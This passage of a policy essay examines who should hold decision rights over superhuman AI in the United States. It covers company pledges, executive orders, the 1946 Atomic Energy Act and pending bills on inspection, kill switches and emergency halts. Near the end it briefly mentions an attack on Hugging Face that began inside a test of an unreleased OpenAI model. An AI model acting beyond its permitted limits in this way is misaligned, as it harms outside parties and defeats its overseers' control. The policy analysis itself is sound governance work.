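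| Agency | The members, by an ordinary vote | Months | Members that earn money from sales | The country has almost no votes |
| Trust | The company, unless the trust also controls part of the gains | Weeks | The trust's enforcers, if its purpose includes sharing | Trustees who can only veto cannot order a gift |
| FINRA-style regulator | The company | Days to weeks | Shareholders | The regulator has no power over prices |

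None of the four has to agree, though governments sometimes do. In 2003 the United States began a programme that has paid for HIV treatment for millions of people abroad, but a new administration disrupted it in January 2025 by freezing foreign aid. A controller that wants to be generous should put its promise in a contract or treaty that its successor cannot quickly cancel.

Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person in his scheme, but argues that they would have even less under an American national project. Governments and charities could buy shares for them, but $100 million would buy only 0.005% of a company worth $2 trillion.

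General law helps somewhat more. World trade rules allow a government to license local production of a patented drug without the owner's consent, and exempt the poorest countries from drug patents until 2033. These rules don't help if the company keeps the recipe secret, or if nobody in the country can make the drug. The controller could publish the recipe without giving anyone access to the AI that found it, so safety is rarely a good reason to refuse, except where the recipe would also help someone make a weapon.

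### Deadlock

If several bodies must all agree, they may fail to reach any decision. Thomas rejects a committee of agencies as the supervisor because existing committees, such as the Financial Stability Oversight Council, have proved cumbersome.

Deadlock over a release usually does less harm than deadlock over a shutdown. The bodies should therefore have to agree before anything dangerous starts, but any one of them should be able to impose a short halt. A longer halt should need support from more of them. Otherwise, a single body that disliked a developer could shut the developer down by renewing the halt every week.

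If a regulator fails to write a necessary rule, Thomas would also let the supervising agency set a deadline and write the rule itself if the regulator missed it. This would end the deadlock but give more power to an agency under the president's control, so he would require the agency to give reasons, which courts could review.

### Blurred responsibility

When several bodies share a job, each can assume that another is doing it. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member of FINRA, and the SEC received repeated warnings about him, yet neither uncovered his fraud before it collapsed in 2008. FINRA said the fraud was in the investment-advice side of his business, which it had no authority to examine. An AI regulator modeled on FINRA could easily have similar gaps, for example if it tested models while a different agency oversaw the computers they ran on.

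Inspectors who depend on the company they inspect also cause confusion. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, and investigators found fault with both the company and the agency. If an AI passed the regulator's tests and then caused harm, its developer could say it had followed the rules, the regulator could say the developer had withheld information, and the evaluators could say they had not been allowed to examine the system.

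Bodies that share control can still be held accountable if one named body must answer for each kind of decision. A vote to release a model should be on the record, with each member's reasons. Evaluators should list what they asked to see but did not get. This is more complicated than holding a president responsible for everything, but a president who controls the evidence may also be hard to hold accountable.

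In every arrangement except the allied partnership, a company would still decide by default in cases nobody foresaw, even if other bodies held the rights to inspect and to stop. The company could not decide alone if it needed a second key to run the model.

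## Why legislation is needed, and what it must settle

A developer could give an outside body a second key to its model and later take it back, unless a law prevented it. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, likes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, but wants legislation that would require every company to admit them. The stronger claim that only a law can settle who controls superhuman AI is true only if company promises, presidential orders and treaties all fail to settle it.

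### Promises that companies can withdraw

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A new version of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A respectable argument for the change is that a pause by one careful developer may only let a careless one get ahead. But the change removed the promise in close races, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Nobody outside the company could hold Anthropic to the old policy. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a business that deceives the public, but Anthropic made the change openly.

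Some voluntary restraint is real and expensive. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. But the company chose the length of the delay and could change its mind if a rival didn't wait.

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September is also voluntary. It is one page long, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The accord states only that it may make sense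 "over time" to turn these steps into law. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in 2023, and three years later Congress had still not made them compulsory.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines help, but an auditor who found a dangerous model would still have no power to stop it.

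Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the president's Super Intelligence Force, which is following up on the accord. He said Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat", as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports. But the task force can only make recommendations, which are due around 1 February. It is considering mandatory incident reports, which would need legal authority that the accord does not provide.

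The companies also take a legal risk when they cooperate. Under the accord, they will meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI. Competitors who agree to produce less usually break American antitrust law. The president cannot exempt the companies by adding his signature to the accord, but Congress can exempt them by passing a law.

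### Orders that presidents can reverse

A president can act without waiting for Congress, and some presidential orders bind companies. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Seventeen months later he set up a voluntary safety review.

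Industry had a good deal of influence over the new order. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) recounts that Trump postponed a ceremony for a similar policy in May, less than two weeks before he signed the final version. PPC Land reports that the delay followed industry objections, and that the May draft gave officials 90 days to examine a model. The version he signed allows 30. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking him to publish the rules for these reviews.

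The Defense Production Act might support a tougher order, but it is unclear how much tougher. Congress passed the Act in 1950 so that factories would fill military orders first. It is much less certain that a president could also use it to make a developer retrain a model, as the Pentagon threatened to do in February. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them every few years.

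Presidents have even less power to take over a company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it. The Defense Production Act contained a procedure for taking property, but the government had called it too cumbersome for the crisis.

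Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual test for such cases. It holds that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, weakest when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain in a "zone of twilight" where Congress has said nothing. Congress has said almost nothing about superhuman AI, so a president who nationalised a developer by decree would probably lose. But while Truman could give the mills back in full, a president who seized a developer for two months could return the offices and keep a copy of the weights.

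The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call it "presidential regulation" when a president makes rules for private businesses under powers that Congress delegated directly to the president. When an agency makes a rule, it must usually publish a draft, consider comments and defend its reasons in court. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the statute that imposes those requirements does not cover the president. Presidential regulation is therefore fast, but it skips the steps that would reveal a mistaken or self-serving order before it took effect.

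### Treaties and compensation

An international agreement would still require action by Congress. A treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court let Texas ignore an international court's ruling about a Mexican prisoner, although the United States had promised by treaty to comply and President George W. Bush had told the states to do so. The United States joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in 1997, but it needed another law, passed in 1998, to punish violations at home and regulate inspections of private factories. Inspections of data centres would need a similar law.

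Nationalisation also costs money, which only Congress can appropriate. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, normally its market price. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when it listed in November, well over a third of what the federal government collects in a year.

Forbidding something dangerous is much cheaper for the government than taking it for public use. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court let Kansas ban brewing without compensating a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value because of the ban. Congress could probably ban certain training runs on the same basis, though investors would certainly sue.

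A statute can also fail if the president chooses not to enforce it. In April 2024 large majorities in Congress voted to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law the following January. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and kept extending the instruction for about a year while he arranged a sale. The law had made the attorney general, who works for the president, responsible for enforcement.

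In the United States, only a statute can take decision rights away from companies while also binding the president, remaining in force after a change of government and providing funding. But it will settle little if a single official can decline to enforce it.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

On 3 October 1945, eight weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, drafted by War Department lawyers, to control atomic energy. Nine part-time commissioners would have set policy, and a full-time administrator would have run the programme. Serving military officers could have held these posts. People who broke the security rules would have faced long prison sentences. May's committee held one day of hearings, then reluctantly added another.

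Scientists who had worked on the bomb came to Washington to lobby against the bill, and Truman's budget officials warned him that he would have little control over the commission. He stopped supporting the bill. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative with five full-time civilian commissioners. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada revived calls for a military role, so the Senate added a military committee. The committee could see the commission's work on weapons and appeal to the president through the service secretaries, but it could not vote. Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946.

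The Act divided control among a commission, the president and Congress. The commission owned the fissionable material and the plants that made it. The president appointed its members with the Senate's consent, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission could produce bombs only with the president's consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. A joint committee of 18 members of Congress had a right to be kept "fully and currently informed". The government had to compensate people whose patents or materials it took.

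This arrangement kept the programme in civilian hands, but it did not give the civilians a veto. In late 1949 most of the commissioners opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled them in January 1950. Allowing the controller of a superhuman AI to refuse a president would require a stronger law.

The Act's worst mistake was secrecy. It treated almost all information about making bombs or producing nuclear fuel as secret as soon as somebody thought of it, and people who passed it on intending to harm the United States could be sentenced to death. British scientists had helped to build the bomb under a wartime agreement that most of Congress had never seen, but the Act also stopped officials from sharing this information with Britain, which tested its own bomb in 1952.

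Secrecy did more harm because the commission both made the weapons and judged whether they were safe. It told people living downwind of the Nevada test site that they were in no danger, and outsiders lacked the data to check. In 1990 Congress apologised to them and created a fund to compensate those who had developed certain cancers. The government's monopoly also kept private companies from owning reactors until Congress rewrote the law in 1954.

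An AI law could repeat the first mistake by classifying safety findings along with model weights. The drafters of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act had an easier task in one way, because the government already owned the bomb. Congress had to choose between military and civilian control, and no shareholders stood to lose large sums.

### What a statute has to fix

A law must first name the controller. The proposals before Congress in December 2026 would give overlapping jobs to the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Jayapal's proposal that Congress itself approve every AI company worth $1 billion or more. American states stopped approving companies one at a time in the nineteenth century,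 partly because the practice encouraged bribery.

The statute should also say who decides matters it doesn't cover. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a question of great economic and political importance. An agency with a vague mandate could therefore lose in court when it tries to respond to model behavior that nobody had foreseen.

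The trigger determines which systems the controller has power over. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if its operator offers it to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A new model offered to others would fail the revenue test, however dangerous it was, because it would have no sales from the previous year. Training also gets cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given ability halved every year, matching a $100 million model would cost $12.5 million three years later. The Sanders-Casar ban would let its new secretary adjust a computing threshold annually, which is better. A low computing threshold could trigger inspection, and tests of what the model can do could then trigger stronger powers.

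Rules for appointing and removing officials are harder to settle now than in 1946, because the Supreme Court has since weakened Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. The three most serious bills put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. Congress could instead require consent from people the president did not appoint, or use a private body like the one Thomas proposes. If Congress ignored the problem, the president would in practice hold the regulator's powers.

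Giving a power to one secretary also avoids the need for a voting rule. A commission needs one, and that rule should make it easier to order a brief halt than a long halt or an irreversible step.

The proposals differ on who should inspect AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have drafted, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Schiff's MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations. Representative Josh Gottheimer objects that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Using both government and independent inspectors would cost more but make it harder for the president or a developer to suppress a bad result.

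The statute needs to set a standard, a time limit and a penalty large enough to deter defiance for emergency stops. The Kill Switch Act's maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day. Anthropic could pay that with 11% of its third-quarter revenue, which was about $183 million a day. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, people who recklessly break some of its rules could face up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard. A power to cut off the developer's computers would work faster than a fine or the threat of prison, but any cutoff should lapse within days unless a court or a board confirms the order.

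Developers should have a quick way to challenge in court an order that punishes them for criticising the government, as Anthropic's case showed. Others should be able to sue when the regulator does nothing, or the law could go unenforced, as the TikTok ban did. State attorneys general might be a good choice to hold that right. A judge with security clearance could examine secret evidence.

Compensation depends on what the government takes and the date used to value it. If Congress banned frontier training in March and bought a developer in June, it would hope to pay the lower price that followed the ban. A court might treat the two steps as one taking and award the higher price from before the ban. A statute could reduce such disputes by setting the valuation date in advance and by distinguishing a safety restriction, which normally requires no compensation, from a seizure of model weights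 or data centres.

Last, the law needs a review date and a rule for what happens if Congress misses it. Jayapal's charters would last ten years, which seems far too long. Emergency powers over people should expire unless Congress renews them, but limits on dangerous training should stay in force until Congress replaces them. Otherwise, a company could block renewal and wait for the limits to expire.

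### Objections to legislating now

One objection is that Congress is too slow. It passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima, but Wiblin sees growing evidence that AI could do all of AI research as soon as 2027, so even a year may be too long. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If it became law on 3 January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Only the commerce secretary's power to order emergency halts would begin almost at once.

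A law can, however, decide in advance who acts and what happens if they are late, so it need not keep up with every model. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, but would let the developer release it if the agency missed its deadline. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a slow regulator would delay the model. Congress could also shorten the 18-month gap by making developers' own published safety policies binding from the first day, until the regulator had written better rules. Under such a law, Anthropic could not have decided alone to drop its promise to pause.

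Another objection is that a law written today will preserve today's mistakes. The Kill Switch Act, for example, might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers incidents that occur outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others, but the attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

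The best protection against such mistakes is to write the purposes and powers into the statute and leave the numbers to the regulator, which can change them faster. This gives the regulator more residual control, so the rules on removal and courts matter more. State laws also provide a fallback if the federal rules are wrong. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes a proposal to block certain state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, the industry representative on the same panel, replied that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses. Both points are fair, but the few companies that can train frontier models are not small businesses.

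People also suspect that the companies will write the law. On 30 November Amodei published principles for AI legislation. Besides the outside evaluators and blocking power he had already called for, they include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar, co-author of the bill to ban superhuman AI, replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

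A company can support a rule because it is right, because it would hurt rivals more, or both. A mandatory wait would slow Anthropic, but if everyone waited equally, it would also protect whoever was ahead. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he also has a financial reason to oppose one, since it could ruin his company. The industry would still have influence without legislation, as it did when the executive order's review period was cut by 60 days after companies objected. The insiders' draft of 1945 failed because outsiders had time to read it and a different committee was willing to write another. Congress could make that kind of correction more likely by publishing drafts early and hearing from people who would bear the risks but have no lobbyists.

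### The law in December 2026

American states have done more than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois requires safety audits and that California passed laws in October to oversee auditors. These laws give the public and state officials some of the right to inspect, but no official in California or New York can refuse permission for a training run.

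Wiblin wants California to take much bigger steps as a stopgap. The state has unusual leverage because several of the leading developers are based there, though they could move some of their work elsewhere. Democrats also won full control of six more states in November, according to Lau and colleagues.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the state laws. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, so the provider must assess and reduce that risk, protect the model's weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, ordering their withdrawal from the European market, and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, and largely does not cover a model that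 an American developer keeps for its own research.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Decision rights it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | None; companies hire their own auditors |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary | Inspect, if the developer agrees |
| California and New York laws | One in force, one about to be | Inspect, through published plans and incident reports |
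| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Inspect; restrict access or withdraw a model within the EU |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | Stop |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in the House | Inspect; delay release and attach conditions |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House; under revision | Inspect; stop development, release or internal use in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Inspect; grant access, through a licence |
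| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Inspect; grant access; stop; parts of the rights to build and set aims |

The SAFE AI Act goes the furthest of these bills. Hashim and colleagues explain that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research. In effect, CAISI could forbid fully automated AI research. The Act would also hold developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. Unlike the Sanders fund, nothing in the table would give people outside the companies a share of the gains.

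Funding may limit these powers as much as their wording does. Before the new Congress meets on 3 January, House Republicans hope to pass a bill that would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). At the salaries Thomas suggests, that would pay for about 100 engineers and leave nothing for computers.

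The main dispute over wording is whether federal law should override state law. A Senate draft in September would have created a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have displaced state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The original FRONTIER Act would have barred new state obligations on matters such as audits and incident reports. By December, all three leading bills kept stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). The change makes the bills safer and probably harder to pass, because the industry most wants a single national standard in return for accepting regulation.

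In the new Senate, the 56 Democrats will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill. Wiblin thinks that is probably possible. Overriding a veto would be much harder, and President Trump prefers "self-policing". WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that Democrats have not agreed on the core of a bill, on state laws, or on whether the Senate should create a new committee for AI.

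Congress could still pass parts of a law. Wiblin suggests that measures to stop China from stealing model weights might win 70 or more Senate votes, and that whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting might also survive a veto. Members could attach other provisions to bills a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. That route suits funding for CAISI better than a transfer of residual control, which deserves more than a few pages in a rushed bill.

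A disaster could quickly change how members of Congress vote. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bills on subjects ranging from kill switches to criminal penalties, so members would have many to choose from in a crisis. Wiblin expects that many members would know little about AI at that point and would face a furious public. He urges people to draft good legislation while they still have time to think.
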